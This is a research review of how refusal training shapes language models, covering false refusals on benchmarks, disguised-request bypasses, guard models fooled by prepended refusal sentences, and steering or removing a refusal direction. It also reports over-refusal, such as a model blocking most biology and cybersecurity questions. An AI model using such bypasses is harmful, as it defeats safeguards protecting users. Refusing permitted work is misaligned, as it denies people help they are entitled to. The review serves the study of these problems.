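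Level 1 hardly differs from the stripped requests, although it uses other words for the same content. The trained models therefore seem to react more to the harmless subject matter, such as filing cabinets and office documents, than to exact phrases. This subject matter is still a trigger, because retrieving your own documents harms nobody, but a filter for suspicious words would miss it. Xue and colleagues did not test harmful requests without the familiar content, so their experiment covers only the harmless half of the two-by-two test.

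They also examined the hidden states of Llama 2 after prefilled SFT on harmful requests only. For each everyday question from the Koala dataset, they found the 5 to 20 stripped requests with the most similar hidden states at the last token, averaging over layers from the 15th onwards. Questions the model refused were closer to the stripped requests than questions it answered were.

That fits the idea that refusal spreads to similar requests, but the similarity could also result from refusing. Llama 2 refused almost all the stripped requests at this point, and any two requests may look alike at the last token if the model is about to refuse both. A stronger test would measure similarity before training and check whether it predicts later refusals.

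### Training on the stripped requests

Xue and colleagues' simple remedy was to pair the stripped requests with helpful answers and use them as the harmless part of the training data. They had 248 such examples, compared with about 22,000 from Alpaca. The next table gives the results for the uncensored Llama 3 model, including a version trained by reinforcement learning with a rule-based check for harmful answers. The first five rows show false refusal and the last two show harmful compliance.

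| Test | Before | SFT, generic data | SFT, matched data | RL, generic data | RL, matched data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koala | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% | 6.7% | 4.4% |
| JailbreakBench, harmless requests | 10% | 96% | 56% | 67% | 18% |
| GSM8K, grade-school maths | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SQL-1K, database tasks | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% | 2.1% | 1.3% |
| OR-Bench, hard subset | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% | 98.5% | 57.1% |
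| SORRY-Bench | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% | 8.2% | 25.3% |
| HEx-PHI, harmful instructions | 84.6% | 0% | 2.1% | 0.3% | 9.7% |

With SFT, matched data cut refusals of maths problems from 96% to 1%, while compliance with harmful requests on SORRY-Bench rose from 1.4% to 8%. The model still wrongly refused 59% of OR-Bench's hard subset, compared with 17% before training. Xue and colleagues write that their method brings false refusals below the starting rate, but their figures show this in only 2 of 20 comparisons across all models and methods.

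The maths result is the hardest to explain with triggers. The model trained on generic data refused nearly all the school maths problems, even though they have almost nothing in common with requests about burglary. It had probably come close to refusing everything. Xue and colleagues suggest that matched data helped most in technical subjects because words such as "inject" and "drop" are suspicious in one setting and ordinary in another. That could explain the results on database tasks, but not those on maths.

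The pattern is clearer with reinforcement learning. With generic data, the model answered every maths problem but refused 98% of OR-Bench's hard prompts, which were written to resemble harmful ones, so false refusals were concentrated on look-alikes. Matched data reduced that rate to 57%, but the loss of safety was greater, with harmful compliance on SORRY-Bench tripling to 25%.

### Why a few matched examples can beat many generic ones

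Stripped requests weaken the trigger in the same way as the crossed examples in the two-feature model. They mention the filing cabinet without the theft, so refusing because of the cabinet no longer fits the data. Generic harmless requests mention neither, so a model can learn to answer 22,000 questions about recipes and essays and still refuse because of filing cabinets.

Xue and colleagues tested this by training on the level 2 and level 3 rewordings instead. False refusals on Koala rose from 21% to 55% with level 2 and 60% with level 3, about as high as with generic data. Harmful compliance on SORRY-Bench fell from 8% to about 4%. Because the rewordings came from the same requests, these results support the idea that matching is the cause. The jump at level 2 is surprisingly large for a change that drops at most one detail, so a replication would be useful.

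Overlapping gradients are one possible mechanism. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, compared the gradients that different examples produced in Llama 2 during supervised fine-tuning. Harmful examples had similar gradients, so their effects added up. These gradients overlapped little with those from ordinary harmless examples, but much more with those from harmless examples that resembled harmful ones.

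The overlap matters because of what it does to the choice between refusing and answering a look-alike. Let m be the log-probability of a refusal minus the log-probability of a helpful answer. After one small training step on harmful examples,

change in m ≈ η ⟨g_refuse − g_answer, g_harmful⟩

Here η is the learning rate and the angle brackets denote an inner product, which is positive when two vectors point in broadly the same direction. The terms g_refuse, g_answer and g_harmful are the loss gradients for refusing the look-alike, answering it, and refusing the harmful requests, respectively. Chen and colleagues found that g_harmful was more similar to g_refuse than to g_answer. Training steps on harmful requests therefore tend to push the model towards refusing look-alikes, even if the dataset also contains correct answers to them. The gradients from generic examples have almost no component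 in these directions, so they can do little to counteract this effect.

The same algebra holds for DPO if g_harmful is defined as the gradient for the chosen answer minus the gradient for the rejected one. Chen and colleagues measured only SFT, and subtracting the rejected answer's gradient could strengthen or weaken the overlap.

*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which also studies fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with refusals, supports this account. It tracks a small Qwen model and finds that, throughout fine-tuning, training on toxic prompts strongly affects the model's responses to seemingly toxic ones. Even for normal prompts, the probability of refusal reached about 10% in the early and middle phases.

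### False refusal before and after DPO

Xue and colleagues did not test DPO, but other researchers have measured false refusal before and after DPO on safety data. The closest of these studies to a test of pure refusal pairs is *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (Garcia-Gasulla, Tormos and colleagues at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, 2025). The rejected answers were unsafe ones collected from four chat models, and the chosen answers were safe ones from two unrelated models. All the requests were harmful, and many were embedded in jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat refusal.

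With up to about 6,500 pairs, refusal rates on OR-Bench stayed fairly stable in three of the four models, but Llama-3.1-70B's rose above 20% with close to 4,000 pairs. In larger runs, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate reached 35% on the full benchmark and 70% on the hard subset with 50,000 pairs, whereas Qwen-2.5-72B's remained stable even with 100,000. The learning rate cannot explain the difference between Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B, because it was the same for both, but their earlier training may.

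The DPO loss allows a model trained only on harmful requests to learn to refuse everything, but most of these models did not move far in that direction with moderate amounts of data. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues advise against mixing safe requests into this kind of training. Xue's results suggest the opposite, at least for harmless requests that closely match the harmful ones.

Two other groups used XSTest. *DOG-DPO* (Zhang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) trained on 259,000 pairs from five safety datasets. Many of these were probably not refusal pairs, since the datasets included PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) used about 400 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, plus 400 ordinary instructions from Alpaca.

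| Study | Model | False refusal before DPO | False refusal after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Gemma-3-1B | 21.8% | 25.0% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | 12.8% | 16.3% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 40.9% | 45.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | 42.2% | 43.8% |

All four rates rose by two to five points. Zhang and colleagues also trained on subsets of 30,000 pairs. A random subset raised false refusal almost as much as the full dataset did, but a subset that an existing method had selected using AI quality scores lowered it below the starting rate in both models, to 18.6% and 11.9%. The choice of pairs can thus affect false refusal more than the number of pairs does.

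Zhao and colleagues compared DPO with SFT on the same refusal data. SFT slightly lowered false refusal, to 39.6% for Llama and 40.0% for Gemma, which would make DPO the worse of the two. But these rates are hard to interpret because the paper reports testing on 350 safe XSTest prompts, and the benchmark has only 250. The test set may therefore have included some unsafe prompts. If so, some of the refusals counted in the 41% starting rate were correct.

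Whether DPO raises or lowers refusal rates depends on which answers the preference pairs favour. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), DPO on general chat preferences made models refuse harmful requests less often, by 7 to 9 percentage points.

### Counting refusals by keyword

Xue's and Garcia-Gasulla's groups both detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". This takes little effort, but it makes errors in both directions. A helpful answer that says "I cannot recommend just one" could count as a refusal, and an evasive answer without a stock phrase counts as help. When the request is harmful, an apology followed by working instructions counts as safe, and a polite change of subject counts as harmful compliance.

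Responses that combine a refusal with an answer can be common. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) examines models that should decline to answer when an image does not show enough. In one model, 31% of responses were mixed in this way after SFT and 33% after ORPO, a preference method that adds an SFT term. In another model, 24% were mixed after DPO. Excluding these responses did not remove the main effects of training. The task concerns missing evidence rather than harm, so the rates may differ for refusals of dangerous requests.

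Keyword errors are unlikely to explain a drop from 96% to 1% on maths problems, particularly as the untrained model scored 0%, but they could easily affect the rise in harmful compliance from 1.4% to 8%. Training on helpful answers might lead a model to decline harmful requests in more varied language, and a keyword search would count some of those refusals as compliance. The problem is worse when training changes the style of refusal, as it did for Kim and Kim, who found that a refusal phrase in the training answers raises false refusal. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic scoring may miss such distinctions.

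### Guard models that trust an apology

Many developers add a guard model, a separate classifier that checks requests and answers for harm. Guard models are usually language models fine-tuned on labelled examples. Shortcuts are easier to isolate in a guard model than in a model that writes answers, because researchers can change one sentence in the input and see whether the label changes.

Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) began *When Refusal Looks Safe* by counting labels in two datasets used to train guard models. In WildGuardMix, all 10,651 refusals of harmful requests were labelled harmless. In GR-Train, only 114 of 19,750 refusals were labelled harmful. Refusal wording was therefore an almost perfect sign that an answer would be labelled harmless.

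The researchers then added a refusal sentence, such as "I cannot fulfill your request", to the start of harmful answers and left the rest unchanged. In 37.7% of 282 cases, at least one of three such sentences changed the verdict of the guard WildGuard from harmful to harmless. Control sentences, including one about Paris being the capital of France, did so in 0.7%. "Fulfill your request" had no effect on its own, "I cannot" changed 4.6% of verdicts, and the whole sentence changed 21.4%, so the guard was responding to an expressed refusal rather than to one keyword.

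Two guards trained on data derived from another dataset, Aegis2, were much less vulnerable, at 5.6% and 4.9%, close to their control rates. Aegis2 contains 5,200 added safe answers, including direct refusals, explanations of harm and offers of other help. This fits the idea that varied data weakens the shortcut, but the guards also differ in other ways. Training the same guard on each dataset separately would be a fairer comparison.

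Feng and colleagues also suppressed much of the shortcut without retraining. When they switched off between 0.7% and 8.6% of the attention heads and neurons in seven guards, the average rate of changed verdicts fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. The guards recognised genuine refusals about as well as before, so the shortcut and refusal recognition must depend on partly different components.

Guards can also rely on shortcuts when judging requests. In 2025, Panuthep Tasawong and colleagues studied safeguards that associate particular words with harmful or harmless prompts. Some of their tests piled such words into artificial prompts. Feng and colleagues point out that this can change what a prompt means. A guard that changes its verdict may then be responding to new evidence rather than making an error. Adding one refusal sentence to an otherwise unchanged harmful answer avoids most of this ambiguity.

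Guard studies show that a language model can learn a surface cue that coincides with safety labels, even after extensive pre-training. They cannot show how often a chat model does the same, because a guard judges a finished answer, whereas a chat model has only the request when it starts answering. Feng's cue also appears in the answer, and the guards learned from labels through supervised fine-tuning (SFT), not from preference pairs.

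Guards can still affect chat models indirectly, because developers use them to score and select training answers. If a guard rates as safe an answer that apologizes and then gives harmful instructions, that answer could become the chosen one in a preference pair. Garcia-Gasulla's group measured safety with Llama Guard 3 8B, and in Feng's tests refusal sentences changed this guard's rating of 3% to 24% of harmful answers, depending on the dataset and where the sentence appeared in the answer.

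### How often current models refuse harmless requests

Reported rates of over-refusal in 2026 vary widely by subject. Anthropic describes "very low rates of over-refusal" in Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. In cybersecurity coding tests, Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6, but also refuses more harmless ones.

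Independent testers saw far more blocking in Fable 5. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that Artificial Analysis found an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, took over from Fable 5 on about 8% of tasks in the firm's index of economically useful work. Most of those tasks were science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

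These blocks come largely from added safeguards, so they don't measure what preference training taught the model. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifiers around the later Fable 5.1 still block some harmless uses. It says they make fewer such errors than Fable 5's did at launch, but are triggered more easily than Opus 5's. The starting refusal rates from Zhang and colleagues are a better guide to trained refusal in small open models. With partial refusals counted as half, Llama-3.2-3B refused about 13% of XSTest's safe prompts and Gemma-3-1B refused about 22%.

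## Whether refusal carries over to unfamiliar harmful requests

False refusal is one sign that a model has learned surface triggers. Failure to refuse unfamiliar harmful requests is harder to interpret, because requests can be unfamiliar in several ways, and even a model that had learned the reasons for refusing would fail on some kinds of unfamiliar request.

### What each account predicts

| What is new | Example | If the model learned triggers | If the model learned reasons |
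|---|---|---|---|
| The harm | Training on burglary and weapons, then a request to forge a prescription | It refuses only if the request shares wording or subject matter with the training data | It refuses if a reason from the training data also applies |
| The wording | "Blow up a house", then bringing a house down on the people inside | It refuses less often | It refuses as often |
| The language | Training in English, then the same request in Korean | It refuses less often, unless it represents the trigger the same way in both languages | It refuses as often, if it understands Korean well |
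| The setting | Training on chat, then the same request to an assistant that can open web pages | It may refuse less often, because the cue now sits among unfamiliar text | It refuses as often, unless the setting changes who could get hurt |

New wording is the fairest test because the meaning stays the same, so a model that has learned the reasons for refusing should answer only if it fails to understand the request. New kinds of harm give the least clear results. A model could learn that burglary wrongs the owner of a house without learning what is wrong with forging a prescription, so failing to refuse a new kind of harm is consistent with having learned either reasons or surface triggers. Each test also needs harmless requests that are unfamiliar in the same way, because a model that refuses everything would pass the tests in all four rows.

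### New kinds of harm

The direct test would be to train a model on refusal pairs for some categories of harm and measure refusal in the others. Nobody appears to have published such a test with preference pairs of any kind. The nearest studies either use other methods or don't hold out categories.

*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) trained a classifier to label requests as safe or unsafe, leaving out every WildGuardMix example from four randomly chosen risk topics, and then tested it on those topics. The only notable drop was for copyright violations, where accuracy fell to 62.2%. A request for the full text of a novel involves no violence, hatred or danger, and is wrong only because somebody owns the novel. A classifier that had learned what harmful requests generally look like would probably fail there first. However, this is only one topic, and a classifier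 doesn't have to decide how to answer a request, as a language model does.

*C-ΔΘ* (2026) edits a small part of a chat model's weights to make it refuse one category of request (crime, hate, health, legal or sexual content). When tested on SORRY-Bench, refusal spread widely to the other categories. The spread was strongest in Gemma-2-9B-IT and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which the paper describes as better aligned to begin with. Those models would refuse many of the requests without any edit, so not all of that refusal comes from the edit. Still, some spread is plausible if different types of harm share a mechanism inside the model, as *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports.

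Removing refusal in one domain can also weaken it in others. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers removed refusal in one domain and measured it in seven. Removing it for the "safety" domain also lowered it in unrelated domains such as bias, and did so more than removing it for cybersecurity. Domains that the model represented similarly in its early layers were more vulnerable. If each kind of harm had its own triggers, the other domains should have been unaffected. The shared cause could be a general sense of harm or a general habit of refusing.

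*OOD-MMSafe* (2026) tests image-and-text models on hidden consequences, where the danger lies in what would follow from a request and not in what the user intends. The researchers used DPO to train models on 9,247 preference pairs from one safety dataset or 17,328 from another. The average risk-appraisal score of LLaVA-1.5-7B, an old model, rose from 0.09 to 0.30 with the smaller set but only to 0.19 with the larger one. Some of the more advanced models got worse and fell back on template answers. The researchers think these models' reasoning was already better than what the preference labels reflected. The pairs ranked answers by safety score, so many were probably not refusal pairs.

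### New wording

Andriushchenko and Flammarion found in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024) that chat models from several developers often answered a harmful request once someone reworded it without changing its meaning. Those models are now out of date, but a gap between plain and disguised requests persists in small models. *PolicyAlign* (2026) reports that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct complied with 2% to 4% of plain harmful requests and 32% to 39% of disguised ones. Further supervised fine-tuning reduced compliance with disguised requests to about 10%, but the model also refused more harmless requests, and its XSTest score fell from 92% to 73%. Comparable public figures for the leading models of late 2026 are hard to find, and a model this small is a poor guide to how they behave.

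Developers can close a known gap by training on it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion paired 394 reworded versions of 50 harmful requests with a stock refusal, added ordinary conversations, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on the mix with SFT. They tested the model on reworded versions of 50 other harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, it answered 74% of these at least once in 20 tries. When refusals made up 5% of the training mix, this share fell to zero, but the model's refusal rate on harmless requests about similar topics rose from 3% to 22%. When refusals made up 30% of the mix, that refusal rate reached 61%.

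The model also refused requests outside the training data, so it had not simply memorised its examples. But it could have learned to treat the new form of wording as a trigger for refusal. Testing it on harmless requests in the same form would have shown whether it had.

Alarming words seem to matter little on their own. In tests on small models, *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) found that removing them from harmful requests left the refusal rate at 100% in one case and lowered it from 66% to 59% in another.

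### Models trained only on direct refusals

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*, asked whether disguised requests are too hard for a refusal-trained model, or whether the model fails to use knowledge it already has. They trained Llama 3.1 base models with supervised fine-tuning, not preference pairs. In the training data, harmful requests from PKU-SafeRLHF came with direct refusals written by GPT-4o, and ordinary instructions came with helpful answers. The small dataset had 800 harmful requests and 2,500 ordinary ones, and the large dataset had 5,000 harmful requests and 30,000 ordinary ones.

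The researchers tested the models on 200 plain harmful requests and on four sets of disguised ones, labelled A to D in the table. *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, gives the sizes of sets A to D as 200, 200, 100 and 50. The table shows harmful compliance after training on the large dataset. "One answer" means the model's single most likely answer.

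| Requests | 8B, one answer | 8B, 8 samples | 8B, 64 samples | 70B, one answer | 70B, 8 samples | 70B, 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 3.5% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Disguised, A | 45.5% | 20.5% | 5% | 70% | 37% | 13% |
| Disguised, B | 58% | 34% | 16.5% | 94.5% | 71% | 35% |
| Disguised, C | 50% | 32% | 20% | 40% | 29% | 17% |
| Disguised, D | 92% | 64% | 32% | 72% | 48% | 14% |

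With one answer, the 8B model complied with an average of 61% of requests across the disguised sets, and the 70B model with 69%. More data of the same kind did not reliably lower these averages. Moving from the small dataset to the large one cut the 8B model's compliance with plain requests from 7.5% to 3.5%, but its average on disguised requests rose slightly, from 58% to 61%. The 70B model's average on disguised requests fell from 77% to 69%.

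Sampling more answers made a much larger difference. Wang and colleagues report that drawing 128 samples cut harmful compliance on disguised requests by 60% on average. They don't define the figure, but it is presumably a relative reduction, since the 8B model's average after training on the small dataset was already below 60%. They conclude that the models already know enough about safety, but that refusal training fails to draw this knowledge out consistently.

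### What one safe answer in 128 can show

A request counted as resisted if a separate classifier, Llama Guard 3 8B, labelled at least one sample "safe"; the model itself did not have to pick out the safe answer. A request that produced 127 sets of harmful instructions and one refusal would therefore count as resisted, although a user who received one of those answers at random would almost certainly get the instructions.

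This rule produces large improvements from very rare safe answers. If each sample is safe with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one safe answer among N is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With p = 2% and N = 128, that comes to 92%. A model that complied 98% of the time would appear to comply only 8% of the time, with no change in what it had learned.

An answer labelled "safe" is not necessarily a refusal. Random sampling sometimes produces answers that misread the request, drift off the subject or are too vague to help, and the classifier could reasonably call any of these safe. The classifier also makes mistakes, as Feng and colleagues found when they added refusal sentences to harmful answers, and mislabelling one harmful answer out of 128 is enough to make it seem that the model produced a safe one.

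The results show that the model can still refuse most of these requests. To show that it recognised the harm, the researchers would need to sample the same number of answers to harmless requests written in the same disguises. If refusals were just as common there, the harm would not be what caused them. Sampling from the pre-trained model would also show how many safe answers occur without refusal training.

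Their own later experiments contain better evidence. They trained one model to reason and to score its own text for safety. It gave its draft a safety score of 0.0 and then produced the harmful answer anyway, so it could evidently classify the draft as unsafe but did not use that classification to withhold the answer. This is only one example, however, and the model had learned to write such scores from GPT-4o.

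### The bound and the activation plots

To explain why direct refusals carry over badly, Wang and colleagues borrow an informal bound from domain adaptation, the study of how models trained on one kind of data perform on another:

ε_test ≤ ε_train + d + λ

Here ε_test is the rate of harmful compliance on disguised requests, and ε_train is the rate on familiar ones. The term d measures how differently the model represents the two kinds of request, and λ is error that a model of this type could not avoid. For the 8B model, ε_test averages 61% and ε_train is about 3.5%, so d and λ together must be at least about 58 percentage points. The bound alone doesn't show how much of this comes from each term. A large λ would mean that the model can't handle the disguised requests, while a large d would mean that it could if it represented them more like plain harmful requests.

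The researchers argue from the sampling results that the model has the ability, and from plots of its activations that d is large. They used principal component analysis to project the activations at the 22nd layer onto their main directions of variation. In the refusal-trained model, plain harmful requests formed a group well apart from ordinary instructions, but disguised ones overlapped with the ordinary instructions. Layers 15, 17 and 20 showed the same pattern. Two other safety methods, LAT and RR, which act directly on internal representations, kept both kinds of harmful request apart from ordinary instructions.

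These plots are suggestive, but the researchers did not calculate d, and requests that overlap in a simple plot may still differ in directions the plot leaves out. The LAT and RR models also started from Meta's finished chat model rather than from a pre-trained one, so the training method is not the only difference. The plots also seem to conflict with the claim about knowledge. If the model represents a disguised harmful request like an ordinary one, it has probably not detected the harm at that point. It could still contain the information that bombs are dangerous without applying it to the request.

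### Whether the diagnosis applies to preference pairs

*When Safety Becomes An Outlier* supports the idea that training on a stock refusal does little to make a model use the details of a request. Its researchers trained models to give a fixed refusal, a fixed but unrelated sentence, or a natural safety response written for each request. Learning the fixed refusal resembled learning the unrelated sentence. These models were also trained on given answers, and a model that gave one fixed answer to everything would have failed on the ordinary instructions in Wang's data.

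*More is Less* (2025) provides the closest evidence from DPO. It compared pairs whose chosen answers came from GPT-4o with pairs in which the model being trained wrote both answers and a reward model ranked them. The answers in the GPT-4o pairs were easier to tell apart, and training fitted those pairs well, but the resulting models were less safe. The researchers suggest that harder pairs force the model to learn features that matter for safety. Differences in style between GPT-4o's answers and the model's own could also explain the result.

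Zhao and colleagues compared DPO and SFT on the same refusal data and likewise argue that DPO performs poorly outside its training distribution. So the problem is probably not confined to SFT, though Wang's numbers are not estimates for refusal pairs.

### Training on guided reasoning

To fix this, Wang's team replaced the direct refusals with reasoning that ends in a refusal. They gave GPT-4o each harmful request, preceded by guidelines to work in steps, reflect on its progress, score the safety of each step from 0 to 1, and check those scores before giving a final answer. One model discarded responses whose reasoning ignored the guidelines, and another discarded those that failed to refuse. The team then removed the guidelines from the requests and used SFT to train Llama to produce both the reasoning and the refusal, though users see only the final answer.

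With one answer per request and the large dataset, average compliance on disguised requests fell from 61% to 16% in the 8B model and from 69% to 15% in the 70B model. Compliance on the hardest set, D, was still 44% in the 8B model and 38% in the 70B model. The models also scored slightly higher on tests of coding, maths and tool use. Three other base models, from the Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, improved greatly on sets A and B when trained on the large dataset.

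In an ablation on the small dataset, reasoning in steps cut compliance on set B from 50% to 2.5% but barely changed it on set A, from 31.5% to 30%. Adding reflection and safety scores lowered compliance on set A to 11%, and adding the final check lowered it to 4.5%. Much of the gain on set A therefore came from instructions to judge and correct a draft, not from reasoning itself.

The source of the reasoning also mattered. The next table gives the 8B model's average compliance on the four disguised sets, with the basic guidelines and with extra ones on issues like user intent and cultural sensitivity.

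| Model that wrote the reasoning | Basic guidelines | Extra guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 32% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-32B | 52% | 23% |

If the training only drew out what Llama already knew, the choice of teacher should matter less than it does here. But poor reasoning might also be bad at drawing out knowledge, so the table is not conclusive. The consistent benefit from extra guidelines suggests that the content of the reasoning matters, not only its length.

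On a further set of 50 harder requests, the reasoning-trained models complied with 68% (8B) and 58% (70B), compared with 96% and 94% for the models trained on direct refusals. When the researchers added one sentence of guidance before each request, compliance fell to 14% and 4% in the reasoning-trained models. In the direct-refusal models, it stayed at 96% for the 8B model and fell to 84% for the 70B. The researchers wrote the sentence after studying which requests succeeded, so the low figures overstate the benefit. Even so, the sentence helped the reasoning-trained models far more, as one would expect if reasoning training makes a model better at applying a stated consideration.

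Models can also gain this kind of robustness without being taught reasons. Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had much broader training, averaged 14% on the disguised sets before Wang's team changed anything. Reasoning training lowered that to 8%, but RR and LAT, which teach no explanations, lowered it to about 1% to 2%. On XSTest, the reasoning-trained model scored 92%, compared with 95% for Meta's model and 80% for LAT. RR scored 99%, but its training data included XSTest. The models trained on direct refusals have no XSTest score, so it is unknown how replacing those refusals with reasoning affects false refusal.

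### English training and other languages

*Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024) gives the clearest example of preference training working on unfamiliar input. The researchers applied DPO to several multilingual models using 24,576 English prompts, each with a non-toxic continuation as the chosen answer and a toxic one as the rejected answer. They then tested the models on toxic prompts in 17 languages, with 25 short continuations per prompt. A model failed a prompt if even one continuation was toxic, a much stricter rule than Wang's.

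By that measure, toxicity fell from 46.8% to 3.9% in mGPT, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and from 64.2% to 20.1% in Llama 3 8B. The larger models improved less, probably because the researchers adjusted under 2% of their parameters. Every model also became somewhat less fluent.

Li and colleagues traced the effect in mGPT to 36 of its 196,608 neurons. These neurons respond to toxic prompts in many languages and promote related toxic words in several languages at once. Directly reducing their activity cut average toxicity across the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032, and DPO training on English alone also reduced their activity in every language. Transfer was stronger for languages that the model represents more like English (correlation 0.73). The four languages with the least pre-training text, Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, improved least.

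So DPO can change something more general than a response to English words, but that need not be a reason. A neuron that promotes insults in 17 languages is still tied to a kind of vocabulary, and suppressing it doesn't require any assessment of who would be harmed. The pairs also weren't refusal pairs, since the models were continuing text rather than answering or refusing requests.

Studies from 2023 and 2024, reviewed by Li and colleagues, found that refusal of malicious instructions transferred little from English to other languages, even to Chinese, which has plenty of training text. This may be because refusal depends on interpreting the request, while avoiding toxic language depends mostly on the words a model is about to produce.

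### New settings

Refusal can also weaken when a chat model gains tools. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 made a tool call on 21.3% to 44.1% of harmful requests, and that 36.5% to 77.9% of the responses that followed were harmful. The models made the call for 93% to 99% of harmless requests, so they still distinguished between the two. The developers of these 2025 models have not published their full training data, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the remaining refusal came from preference pairs.

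## How models represent harm and decide to refuse

A model that answers a disguised harmful request may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected the harm and answered anyway. A false refusal can also have two causes. A model might refuse to help blow up a balloon because it represents the request as harmful, or because the words "blow up" trigger a refusal even though it represents the request as harmless. The replies look the same in each case, so researchers have looked inside the network to tell the causes apart.

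### Reading, steering and pruning

For each token, a language model keeps a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, and updates it layer by layer. The list depends only on that token and the ones before it. The final version of the list for the prompt's last token determines how the reply starts.

A linear probe reads these lists. The simplest kind averages the activations for a set of harmful requests, does the same for harmless ones, and subtracts:

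r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless

The difference r is a direction, and a new request scores high if its activations point in that direction. A probe alone gives only correlational evidence.

Steering gives causal evidence, because the researcher changes the activations and watches the reply. With r scaled to length 1, there are two ways to change the activations x:

adding the direction: x + αr

removing the direction: x − (x·r)r

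If the reply changes, the direction can influence it. But a large α can push the activations to values that no real request would produce, so a changed reply does not prove that the model normally uses the direction to decide whether to refuse. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) uses both operations only as tests of relevance and does not claim that the directions it finds mediate refusal.

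Pruning sets some of the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, to zero. If the model then loses one ability but keeps others, the lost ability needed those weights, though they may not be enough to produce it on their own.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, removed one direction from chat models' activations at every layer and token. The models then complied with many of the 100 harmful requests in a benchmark, almost all of which they had refused before. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests. Later results suggest that a single direction explains only part of refusal. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), removing such a direction cut refusal of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) finds that even five directions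 together do not fully capture refusal in general contexts, as opposed to refusal on safety grounds.

### Two signals at two positions

Arditi's direction came from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. Chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so this comparison mixes harm with refusal, and the direction may not be the model's representation of harm.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished a model's representation of harmfulness from its representation of refusal by studying harmful requests that it had answered and harmless requests that it had refused. They checked whether the activations for each of these requests were closer to those for harmful requests the model had refused or to those for harmless requests it had answered.

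The exceptions grouped differently depending on the token examined. Chat software adds a few fixed tokens after the user's request to close the user's turn and open the assistant's. At the last token of the request, the exceptions grouped by harm, so a harmful request that the model had answered was grouped with other harmful requests. At the last fixed token, just before the reply, they grouped by behaviour, so the same request was grouped with others the model had answered.

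Zhao and colleagues studied these positions because models refused much less when the fixed tokens were missing. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, repeated that experiment on 18 models and found that the models mostly became incoherent instead of complying. Without the tokens, the number of harmful requests counted as "accepted" by Llama-3-8B rose from 39 to 226, largely because of replies that did not comply. Some of the original exceptions were therefore probably mislabelled. Mishra's team still found separate signals at the two positions, using a different test on 15 models.

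The harmfulness and refusal signals also have nearly perpendicular directions in Llama 2, where Zhao and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of about 0.1 between them (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). They tested only finished chat models that had been through several kinds of training, so their results describe what refusal pairs may act on but cannot show what the pairs contributed.

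### A question that separates judgement from refusal

Steering along either direction made Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 refuse harmless requests, so refusal rates alone could not show that the directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly", a word of agreement, if the request could cause harm, and "No", which sounds like a refusal, if it could not.

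| Request | No steering | Steered on harm | Steered towards refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (pushed towards harmful) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (pushed towards harmless) | No |

Pushing the cake request along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly". If the direction simply promoted refusal, the answer should have stayed "No". The change is good causal evidence that the direction affects the model's answer about harm separately from its tendency to refuse.

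The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker. Zhao and colleagues conclude that it usually does not change the model's judgement, because the answer about the cake stayed at "No". But a push towards refusing words would produce "No" whatever the model's judgement. The same push also changed the answer about the bomb request to "No", and it is hard to believe that the model had come to consider bombs safe. In comments on *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a forum post about the research, Zhao and colleagues describe the direction as eliciting refusal words in a shallow way, which may differ from a real decision to decline. Neutral answers such as "A" and "B" would show more clearly whether the judgement changes.

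### Refusing what looks harmless inside

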